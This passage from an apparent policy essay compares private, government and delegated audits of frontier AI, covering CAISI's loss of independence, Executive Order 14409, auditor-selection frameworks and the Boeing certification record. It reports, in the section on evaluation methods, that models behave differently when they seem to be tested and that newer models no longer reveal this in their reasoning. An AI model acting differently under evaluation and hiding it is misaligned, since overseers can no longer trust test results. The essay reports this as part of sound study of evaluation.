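The letter's signatories call on companies to admit evaluators, and say that conditions like these should increasingly be standardised, codified and enforced. They don't ask for any particular law, so the letter is better evidence of what researchers think a good mandate should contain than of support for one. Many signatories also run evaluation organisations that stand to gain from more work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are closely tied to AI companies through donors and staff. For example, Page Hedley, who heads the member organisation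 Guidelight and signed the letter in a personal capacity, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are a reason not to let evaluators alone decide who counts as independent, though they do not make the conditions wrong.

### Would companies do only the minimum?

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, worries that a mandate could weaken the audits it requires. He told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations commissioning an assessment only to satisfy a law tend to do as little as the law allows. Assessors may then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes.

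CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which he co-wrote, cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT warns that a badly designed system could even protect AI companies more than it protects people. Brundage and colleagues list evidence for use in court among the benefits of an audit to a developer, and a company that had passed a shallow audit might use it to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

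Bauer-Kahan replies that voluntary tests can be just as superficial, and that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and widen an audit when they find something unexpected, which would make the audit harder to prepare for than a fixed list of questions.

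These replies deal with much of the objection. Even a minimal audit would be an improvement at a company that now admits nobody, and the law can set a floor that leaves companies already doing more free to continue. Cooperation remains a problem, because a law can require a company to make its staff available for interviews but can't make them forthcoming, as OpenAI's staff were with METR's investigators. A company might also cut back a generous voluntary arrangement once a more limited one satisfied the law. New York's experience suggests that lawmakers should consider this risk before they define the scope of an audit, since a narrow duty may change very little.

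### Are the methods good enough?

The other objection is that evaluators do not yet know how to do the job. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. An employer group made a similar argument earlier in comments collected by NTIA, opposing mandatory outside audits of AI in employment until mature and accepted standards existed.

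Evaluation is difficult partly because models can respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August, Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent user. The average effects were small, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models answered more cautiously and produced longer, more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do so visibly, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect. An evaluator's results may therefore reflect how a model responds to evaluators in particular. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

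Test results may not carry over to ordinary use either, Alex Mallen of Redwood says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that evaluations are less accurate for systems of interacting agents than for single models. An international network of government institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, but it covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability (NAAIMES, 2026). Network members were still discussing how to evaluate agents (AISI, 2026). The best-standardised methods are therefore of limited use for studying incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

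One reply is that legislators should require outside assessments first and let regulators set the minimum criteria afterwards. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's frontier AI law, proposes this. Agreeing on standards could take a long time, especially if developers decide in the meantime how much access evaluators get. The assurance levels help somewhat, since an auditor can state that a conclusion is only AAL-1 and depends on the company's word.

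This answers the objection to mandated access, but not the objection to giving test results legal force. METR worked out what the agents had done from OpenAI's transcripts, without needing a validated test. A right to see such records would be useful now, and immature tests are, if anything, a reason to look at more than test scores. Deeper access might also help evaluators detect when a model recognises that they are testing it, though it carries security risks. A law that automatically cleared or banned a model based on its test score would need much better tests than evaluators now have.

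Qualified people are also still scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work that none of its members understands. If he is even roughly right, a broad mandate that took effect before such teams existed would produce many of the minimal audits O'Shaughnessy fears.

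## The case for testing inside government, and its record

A government that tests models with its own staff doesn't have to wait for enough private auditors to appear, though it competes for the same scarce experts. It can pay them from public funds, show them secret information and act on what they find. Britain and the United States both have offices that do this work. In 2026 the American office, CAISI, lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports, and its staff began answering informally to the White House. Some of these problems could happen to any public tester, while others came from how the Trump administration set up and ran the testing.

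### What public testers can do

Government testers have their clearest advantage when the important knowledge is secret. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a chemical weapon. An evaluator may be able to tell from published science that the instructions are roughly right. An official with access to intelligence may also know which step has caused past attempts to fail, and can check whether the model gets that step right. A private evaluator without that knowledge could greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

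CAISSI's classified testing uses such knowledge. In May 2026, CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced that evaluators from across government can take part. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security.

*Check Before Launch*, Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, lists easier access to classified information among the advantages of government testing. Sexton says only that access would be more cumbersome for private companies, and governments do clear some contractors for secret work. Many useful tests, including attacks on simulated networks, need no classified information. The government's advantage is therefore greatest for weapons and for vulnerabilities that only its agencies know about.

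A public tester also needs no fee from the developer, so CAISSI does not lose a customer if it finds that a model is dangerous. But it can still lose access, because developers hand over their models voluntarily and, as Sexton points out, can withdraw at any time. In that respect, CAISSI is in much the same position as METR.

Government testers are also supposed to answer to the public, whereas private evaluators have no comparable duty to explain themselves to voters. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. A buyer can look up how a car performed, and a member of Congress can ask the agency why it approved a weak standard.

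The remaining advantage is enforcement. A private evaluator that finds a serious danger can warn the developer, the authorities or, if its contract allows, the public. A government can stop the release if it has the legal power. Sexton notes that CAISSI sits in the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced AI chips. Officials there already decide whether companies may sell a sensitive technology, and power over model releases would fit alongside that work.

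### Proposals for compulsory testing

Sexton wants federal law to require vetting before any developer releases a frontier model in the United States. The evaluation would have to determine whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed could not be released to the public. Companies that defend critical infrastructure would get approved models first. Any decision to block a model would expire after a set time and be as reversible as possible. Testing would continue after release, and the public would see as much of the reasoning as is practical.

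He illustrates this need with the case of Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who took no part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had found Fable 5 more dangerous than its rivals. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions but did not explain why, or say what Anthropic had changed to make the model safe.

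Sexton suspects that officials treated Anthropic unfairly, because they responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he thinks had similar capabilities. He bases the similarity on how the two models compare at coding. Models that code equally well can have safeguards of very different strength, so the comparison does not show that officials singled out Anthropic. His complaint that they gave no reasons is better supported. Without reasons, nobody outside the government can tell whether the directive was a sensible precaution or a punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

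The memo makes a stronger case for compulsory vetting than for having the government do it. Sexton considers both CAISSI and licensed private auditors reasonable choices, and says either would improve on the present system if the vetting met his conditions. He also names two drawbacks of choosing CAISSI. Developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to approve a product. And a president who controlled releases through CAISSI could interfere again, as he did with Fable 5, for reasons that had nothing to do with safety.

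The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is a firmer commitment to government testing. It would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a new Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying a system. The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has staff and buildings cleared for secret work. Vetting was still voluntary when Sexton wrote in August 2026.

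Both proposals would attach legal consequences to test results, although government staff have the same immature methods as private evaluators. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Earlier methods checked whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check after making a huge mistake along the way, and only someone who read the whole record of its steps would notice.

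Sexton accepts part of this point. He says a finding that a model is safe is an assessment rather than a scientific fact, so he wants testing to continue after release. Time limits on decisions would also reduce the harm from a wrong result. They help more when officials have wrongly blocked a model than when they have wrongly approved one, because a thief or a customer may misuse an approved model before a later test finds the problem.

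### The British institute

A public tester can have a sizable budget, as UK AISI does. The Associated Press puts the budget of CAISI, its American counterpart, at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for UK AISI. Britain spends this much even though most leading developers are American.

The institute has used its resources for demanding technical work. In 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on a simulated network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. Officials learn more from a long sequence than from separate puzzles, because a model that can find a weak password and copy a database might still fail to get from one to the other. Counting the steps a model completes shows how much of a real attack it could carry out without a skilled person's help.

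British and American testers found safety problems that developers then fixed, which is probably the best evidence that government testing does some good. It doesn't show that private evaluators would have missed them.

UK AISI gets much of its access by agreement. Microsoft, for example, announced an agreement with the institute in May 2026 alongside its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said rigorous testing was essential to building trust in advanced AI systems. Developers therefore have their own reason to invite government testers, whose involvement may reassure customers.

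But an agreement with a developer does not protect the institute from the developer's own government. The Trump administration blocked early access to American models until October 2026, and a larger budget could not have lifted that block. Even a British law requiring access might not have helped, because a developer would have faced conflicting demands from two governments and might have delayed its British release. Countries without leading developers can build good testing institutes, but what those institutes can examine before a release depends partly on the US government.

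### American testing by agreement

The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation imposed in the name of national security, but the centre kept testing models for much the same dangers, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes.

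In April 2026, White House officials forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. It is reasonable to worry about a former employee judging a company's models, and critics raise the same worry about private evaluators. But Burns had given up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to take the job, and the officials presumably knew his employment history when the centre hired him. His removal during that dispute gave later directors a reason to consider how the White House might react to their decisions.

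Chris Fall took over, and on 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Five developers, not including Meta, had now agreed to testing before release. The centre had already tested some unreleased advanced models.

The five agreements gave the government good insight into the most advanced American models without legislation, but they had two weaknesses that soon became important. The centre had no permanent legal standing, so the administration could change its work by instruction. It also had no clear obligation to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency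 about the tests. The centre had published some of its findings voluntarily, but more senior officials could stop it from doing so.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration considered a larger role for government that spring, and some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the plans shrank. In late May, the White House invited AI executives to watch the president sign an order, then cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Even the draft he refused to sign had described its testing framework as voluntary and ruled out compulsory licensing.

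On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text as Executive Order 14409. The official version, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up the testing as follows:

- Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
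- The director of the NSA decides which models count, after consulting other officials.
- Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building counts. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
- The government and the developer choose these trusted partners together.

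The order says that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the government used export controls to suspend Fable 5. The order had left those existing powers in place, so a developer could take part in the voluntary process and still have its model suspended by a directive. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the suspension might affect companies' willingness to comply. A developer that expected honest test results to lead to a ban might prefer not to share them.

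Because the review is voluntary, a developer may decline to take part. The threshold may also exclude models that are dangerous in ways the officials did not foresee. The order sets an upper limit of thirty days but no minimum, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the review could be too short to find the risks. The order uses only hacking ability to decide which models are covered, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground alone. Biological and chemical testing remained under CAISI's separate agreements.

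Another objection, made in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. The NSA shares the work of developing the benchmark with other agencies, which weakens the criticism a little. But all of them work for the same president, and the benchmark is classified. If the threshold required a model to complete every stage of an attack without help, a model that needed a human for one easy stage would escape review. Outside experts who could see that this was a mistake would never learn what the threshold was.

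The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres assess the standards. These are private or university-run organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that do long-term work for the government and have the necessary secure facilities. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The arrangement would put a second group of experts between the developer and the NSA, but would make the process somewhat slower. It would do less to address political pressure, because the Defense Department funds these centres and also contains the NSA.

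### Silence and a shorter chain of command

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) attributes this to people familiar with the matter whom the Wall Street Journal interviewed. White House officials also had the centre remove its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models internally and to work with other agencies.

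The same report describes a struggle over who should do the testing. Some officials thought the order had given a new group the work the centre already did. A national security memorandum from the same week named security officials in its section on AI threats and left the centre out. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. It may have done so because it respected the centre's technical work, as its chief global affairs officer said, and it may also have preferred a familiar civilian office to security agencies that could be quicker to delay a release.

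The administration finished the voluntary testing framework by the order's August deadline, according to a White House official cited by Stanciuc. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the text had still not been released in September. The test questions should stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well, but there is less reason to withhold the rules about who tests a model, how long they have and what happens afterwards. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell how much time a developer that claims to have cooperated gave the government to test its model.

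Members of Congress asked in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports, and by November it had not resumed. The centre had originally paused publication to wait while agencies implemented the order. Parts of that work may have continued after August, but by November the framework itself had been ready for three months. The chemistry benchmark the centre built with Scale AI is public, but it does not replace the missing assessments of individual models.

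Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, also became the centre's acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. Lutnick had apparently invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time Burns lost his job.

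In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It still describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department. If these accounts are right, the centre's independence had been limited since the spring.

### Can one public office be starved, silenced or directed?

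CAISSI has little money. Its budget is either $10 million or, according to Sexton, $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million. METR used $400,000 worth of computing free of charge for one investigation at OpenAI. If CAISSI had to pay for that computing, it would spend 4% of a $10 million budget before paying any salaries.

The administration has also kept CAISSI from publishing reports for at least five months. This does less damage than stopping the tests would, because developers can still fix problems that CAISSI shows them in private, and officials still learn what the models can do. But other researchers can't check or build on the centre's methods, and the public can't tell whether the centre found a new model harmless, found it dangerous and was ignored, or never tested it.

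There is less evidence that anyone has dictated CAISI's findings. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or soften them to please the technology industry, but its report gives no example. The White House has removed a director, stopped publications and moved staff. These actions give it the means to influence findings and may make staff cautious without any instruction. Because the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would find it very hard to detect a change made under pressure.

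Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, makes a different political objection. He told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A government can test very well for the dangers its officials fear, such as a cyberattack on a power station, and still neglect a chatbot that makes teenagers more depressed, even if the chatbot harms more people.

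Supporters of the new arrangement think that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. The Fable 5 directive gives this argument some force, because even an independent tester is of little use if officials do not consult it before important decisions. The officials who received the jailbreak report had taken no part in earlier evaluations, and a CAISSI expert in the White House could have told them what those evaluations had found.

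By November, though, most of the promised benefits had yet to appear. The Associated Press reported no increase in the $10 million budget, although the change was recent and a new budget takes time. Two White House officials had co-managed the centre for about seven months. In that time it lost two directors and was barred from publishing, a ban that one of the co-managers, Cairncross, had helped to impose.

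Then, in November, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports. A person familiar with the change said that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job and that Davies had the right skills. She may well be better for CAISSI, but the centre lost any influence it had gained through Cairncross and now has to establish itself with her. A budget and powers set by law would be harder to lose in a change of staff.

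### Faults that a better law could remove

A government tester can have a larger budget, as the British institute shows. Congress could also require developers to submit their models, so that testers would not have to rely on voluntary access. It could give CAISSI a permanent legal basis, as some draft bills would, and make it harder to remove a director without a good reason. It could also require the centre to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, with the dangerous details removed. Under such a law, Cairncross could not have stopped the reports with an instruction.

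Secrecy is harder to separate from government testing, because one of the main advantages of such testing is access to classified knowledge. The more a test relies on that knowledge, the less of it the government can publish. A tester might truthfully report that a model had crossed a danger threshold but be unable to explain how it reached that conclusion. The public would have to trust the office, and would have more reason to do so if it could inspect the office's unclassified work. The administration has kept much of that work private too, and classification alone does not explain why.

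Collecting secrets in one place also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers. Private evaluators would hold dangerous information too, but a government that tested every frontier model would hold all the developers' secrets at once. Better security could reduce this risk but not remove it.

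Governments also face conflicting aims. The Trump administration wants the United States to dominate AI, and Sacks warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow deployment. An official who delays an important model may be working against the president's economic policy. Other governments also want investment and tax revenue from successful AI companies. Separating the testers from the officials who promote the industry would help, but the same cabinet usually sets the budgets of both.

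Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asks what role government testing has if the largest developers are also being encouraged to hire outside evaluators. One possible role is running tests that private evaluators cannot, such as those based on classified knowledge. Private evaluators could catch what a government office misses or hides. Even if a law required CAISSI to publish its results, the administration could classify an embarrassing one. An outside evaluator that had examined the same model, and did not need official permission to publish, could still report its own findings.

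## The case for dividing the work by type of audit

Government testers and private evaluators are good at different things, so a government could give each the audits that suit them. To decide which those are, Stein and colleagues studied nine high-risk industries, looked for the conditions under which public bodies do most of the auditing, and applied the pattern to AI. They concluded that public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks, such as help with weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could do governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks.

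### Nine industries compared

Eight of the cases are American, and the ninth is the European Union's auditing of large online platforms. Stein and colleagues rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors. Four of these make up what they call "criticality":

- Risk uncertainty is how poorly people understand the dangers. The researchers estimated it mainly from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft.
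- Harm to outsiders is how badly the risks could hurt third parties. For this they used the likelihood and impact of accidents in Britain's National Risk Register.
- Verification cost is how hard it is to check a company's claims. An industry rates high if auditors must run experiments in real conditions, and low if a simulation is enough.
- Information sensitivity is how much damage a leak of the audit material could do, judging by how strictly the government restricts access to it.

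The remaining factors (market concentration, the rarity of the skills, and public attention) mostly affect whether a public body can do the work. An industry with few companies needs fewer audits, rare specialists are expensive to hire, and an agency can more easily get funding for a danger that is in the news.

The table gives the criticality ratings. Its last column shows how many of an audit's three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) involve the public body.

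| Industry | Risk uncertainty | Harm to outsiders | Verification cost | Information sensitivity | Steps involving the public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | Medium | High | Medium | High | Three |
| Aircraft | Medium | Medium | High | High | Three |
| Medical software | Medium | High | High | Low | Three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Three |
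| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Low | Medium | Low | High | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Low | High | Low | High | One |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | One |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | One |
| Securities ratings | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | One |

Public bodies do more where criticality is higher, but the severity of possible harm does not fully explain the pattern. The failure of a national power grid would be catastrophic, yet the public body's role in grid cybersecurity audits is mostly limited to developing the standards. The four industries with public involvement in all three steps are exactly those that rate at least medium on both uncertainty and verification cost. Nine cases are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that a government can more safely hand over dangerous work when people already agree on how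 to check it.

On that reading, the immaturity of AI testing is a reason to involve government. A public body that runs the tests learns what works and can later write standards for private auditors to follow. Stein and colleagues found this pattern in several industries, including aviation and healthcare. Public bodies there used their continuing access to information to develop more standardised guidelines, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work.

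### From the ratings to a choice of auditor

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps. A government first asks whether an audit is critical. If it is, the audit needs an independent auditor, either a public body or a private or academic auditor that a public body has appointed. The company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standard.

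The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them up efficiently. A public body may be able to do a dozen sensitive audits a year but not thousands of routine ones, while a private market can expand to handle that volume.

The last step is to match the auditor to the job. Public bodies are independent of the company but slow to grow. Publicly appointed auditors are specialists the company didn't pick, though the appointment process can cause delays. Auditors chosen by companies can expand fastest, but wanting to be hired again gives them a reason to be lenient. A developer's own staff know the product best but are the least independent.

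The method does not settle how critical AI is. Stein and colleagues averaged all seven factors, counting low as 1 and high as 3, and gave nuclear cybersecurity 2.66 and power grids 1.86. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7, below power grids, to 2.86, above every industry they studied. The score a government reaches will depend on whether it thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. Rating each kind of audit separately helps, because people who disagree about AI as a whole may still agree that a weapons test is more sensitive than a set of chemistry questions.

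### A weapons test and a safety plan

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help someone make a virus more contagious. The model refuses to answer, so evaluators inspect its internal workings, suppress the activity that accompanies refusal, and ask again. Even then, they cannot be sure how much the answers would help a real attacker. An attack would harm people who neither built nor used the model. The work needs experts in both biology and machine learning, and much of it is manual. A detailed report could help an attacker or leak into the training data of a later model.

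This test is critical on every count, so the developer should not choose the auditor. Few companies train such models, so a public body can manage the number of tests. If the government lacks people who can study a model's internal workings, it can appoint outside experts, as the EU's AI Office can. Stein and colleagues suggest a joint team of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. The developer's staff know how the model works, so they would be useful for collecting evidence, but they should not help judge it.

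Suppose a developer has published a safety plan that commits it to run certain tests before each release, have a named executive approve the results, and tighten security if a model crosses a threshold. An auditor checks the dates of the tests, reads the approval and interviews the people involved. Much of this resembles ordinary compliance work. The documents may be confidential, but most of them would not help anyone build a weapon. A private auditor could do this work, with a public body setting standards for auditors and penalising bad work.

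The two jobs also differ in size. Stein and colleagues asked eleven specialists how many people each kind of audit would need. Documenting a developer's system for managing risks would take one or two people one to four weeks. Drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities with white-box access could take 10 to 100 people for a month if the risks prove to be high.

But the safety plan may depend on the weapons test. If the developer says its model is below the threshold, an auditor who sees only the paperwork can confirm that the right person approved the result, but not that the result was correct. The public tester would have to tell the auditor which side of the threshold the model was on, which it could do without revealing how it found out. Some governance audits also need more than compliance skills. For example, METR had to understand AI research to see why Anthropic's staff survey was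 weak evidence.

So "governance audit" is too broad a category to assign to one kind of auditor. Checking whether a company followed its plan is fairly routine, but judging whether the plan is good enough is not, because the risks are uncertain and no standard exists. The reasoning of Stein and colleagues implies that an auditor the company did not choose should make that judgment.

### How many public staff?

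Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a country like the United States would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI, if the risks and market concentration stay high. They divided the number of staff who do audits at each American regulator by the revenue of the industry it oversees, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The last column below repeats their calculation for an industry four times as large.

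| Industry | Audit staff | Revenue used | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry | Scaled to $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | about 1,800 | $63 billion | 600–900 | 2,400–3,600 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | about 40 | $0.36 billion | 1,250–2,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| Medical devices | about 1,200 | $185 billion | 100–200 | 400–800 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | fewer than 30 | $0.81 billion | 250–400 | 1,000–1,600 |

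For aviation, 1,822 staff and $63 billion come to about 29 people per billion dollars, which would mean roughly 720 staff for AI. The nuclear figure is much less reliable. The researchers arrived at 36 staff by assuming that a larger group divided its time equally among its duties. They report about 67 people per billion dollars, but 36 people and $0.36 billion come to 100 per billion, which would mean 2,500 staff for AI rather than at most 2,000. The $0.36 billion is the estimated market for nuclear plants' cybersecurity, not the plants' revenue, while the AI figure covers the whole industry, so the comparison greatly inflates the number of staff.

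Even with better data, revenue would be a poor guide to how many audits a country needs, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that sells the same model to twice as many customers doubles its revenue, but auditors have no new model to test. A model that a company uses only internally may earn nothing and still need testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

It makes more sense to count models and the work each one needs. The same eleven specialists thought that, if the risks prove high, four kinds of test could each occupy 10 to 100 people for a month: attacks by outside experts, attempts to draw out hidden capabilities, studies of how people use the model, and studies of its effects on society. Judging the results would take another 3 to 20 people, and managing the project 2 to 5. That adds up to 45 to 425 person-months per model, or about 4 to 35 people for a year.

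If developers released twenty new models or major updates a year, auditors would need about 75 to 710 full-time staff for these tests. That number would not change if the industry's revenue quadrupled but releases stayed at twenty a year. Government would need fewer of these staff if private auditors did some of the tests. The estimates are rough and date from early 2024, before agents became a large part of the problem, but they also suggest a need for dozens or hundreds of people. CAISSI's $10 million budget would pay for about 67 people at $150,000 each, the lower of two salaries that Stein and colleagues give for a deep-learning engineer, and would leave nothing for computing.

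### What aviation shows about the method

Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry, but acknowledge that they did not measure whether the audits work. Their argument assumes that auditing goes better when the auditors suit the conditions of the industry. But politics and accidents of history also shape who does the auditing, as they point out, so existing arrangements may not be good ones, and a government that copied them could repeat their mistakes.

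Aviation is a hard case for the method because public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps and serious failures still happened. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues for independent checks on AI by comparison with Boeing, which it says would not decide alone whether a plane was ready to fly if testing revealed a structural problem. But Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

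Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, describe how this came about. Before 2004, the FAA appointed engineers inside each company to check its products. The company paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. Under a newer programme, Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA instead approves a unit within the company. That unit chooses the staff who do the checks, and the company manages them.

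This can give employees duties they can't reconcile. A Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers describes a man who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while preparing General Electric's engines to pass those tests.

The FAA was supposed to oversee this work but checked little of it. Government inspectors reported in 2015 that one FAA employee oversaw nearly 400 manufacturing staff working on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year. The agency's model for deciding how many inspectors it needed left out its Boeing office.

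Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Their flight-control software, MCAS, had behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not trained for. Good Morning America reported that House investigators found Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which concealed important information from pilots. It also reported that the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* called the regulatory system fundamentally flawed because a plane that complied with the rules had crashed twice in less than five months.

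The crashes expose a weakness in the three-step logic, which depends on correctly deciding which audits are critical. Boeing made the wrong decision about its own software. An AI developer could make the same mistake, or could describe a dangerous capability as routine to keep officials away from it. The public body therefore has to make this decision itself, and needs enough access to notice a danger that the developer has not mentioned.

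They also cast doubt on the aviation-based staffing estimate, which scales the number of people the FAA had to the AI industry. If the FAA had too few inspectors where it mattered, the estimate for AI includes the same shortage.

A panel of outside safety specialists judged the process more favourably, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The specialists found it effective and credited it with helping to create the world's safest aviation system. They wanted changes but opposed dismantling delegation. A later panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

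The Boeing case shows that a public body can formally be in charge of an audit while someone else does most of the checking. It is weaker evidence against outside auditors than it may seem, because the certification staff worked for Boeing itself. The two crashes also do not show that delegation made flying more dangerous overall, though a good overall record would not excuse the failures that led to them.

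### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield think independent private regulators would have done better than Boeing's own staff. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark worked at OpenAI when they published their proposal and is now at Anthropic. The proposal, which they call "regulatory markets", gives private bodies a larger role than auditing does, because a private regulator would also write the detailed rules and could penalise a company for breaking them.

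For self-driving cars, it might work like this:

1. The government sets a result that the industry must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it.
3. Each car company must hire one of the licensed regulators, but can choose which and can switch.
4. The regulator monitors data from the cars, looks for behaviour that makes accidents more likely, and requires changes.
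5. The government tracks the accidents of each regulator's clients, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that falls short.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose a market in which elected governments would choose the goals of regulation and private firms would compete to find the best methods. They present this as a solution to two problems. Legislators rarely know enough to write good technical rules for AI. Industry standards bodies know more, but voters cannot hold them to account, and many of the choices are political. For example, engineers can measure how often a facial recognition system misidentifies people of different races, but the public should have a say in how much difference is acceptable. The prospect of profit would also attract investors, as well as engineers who would not join a government agency. A developer's safety team might even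 leave to start its own company.

Hadfield and Clark would move at least some red-teaming of frontier models (deliberate attempts to make them produce harmful output) from developers to these licensed firms. This fits well with what Stein and colleagues propose for simple black-box tests, but conflicts with their view that the most sensitive tests need a public body or an auditor it appoints.

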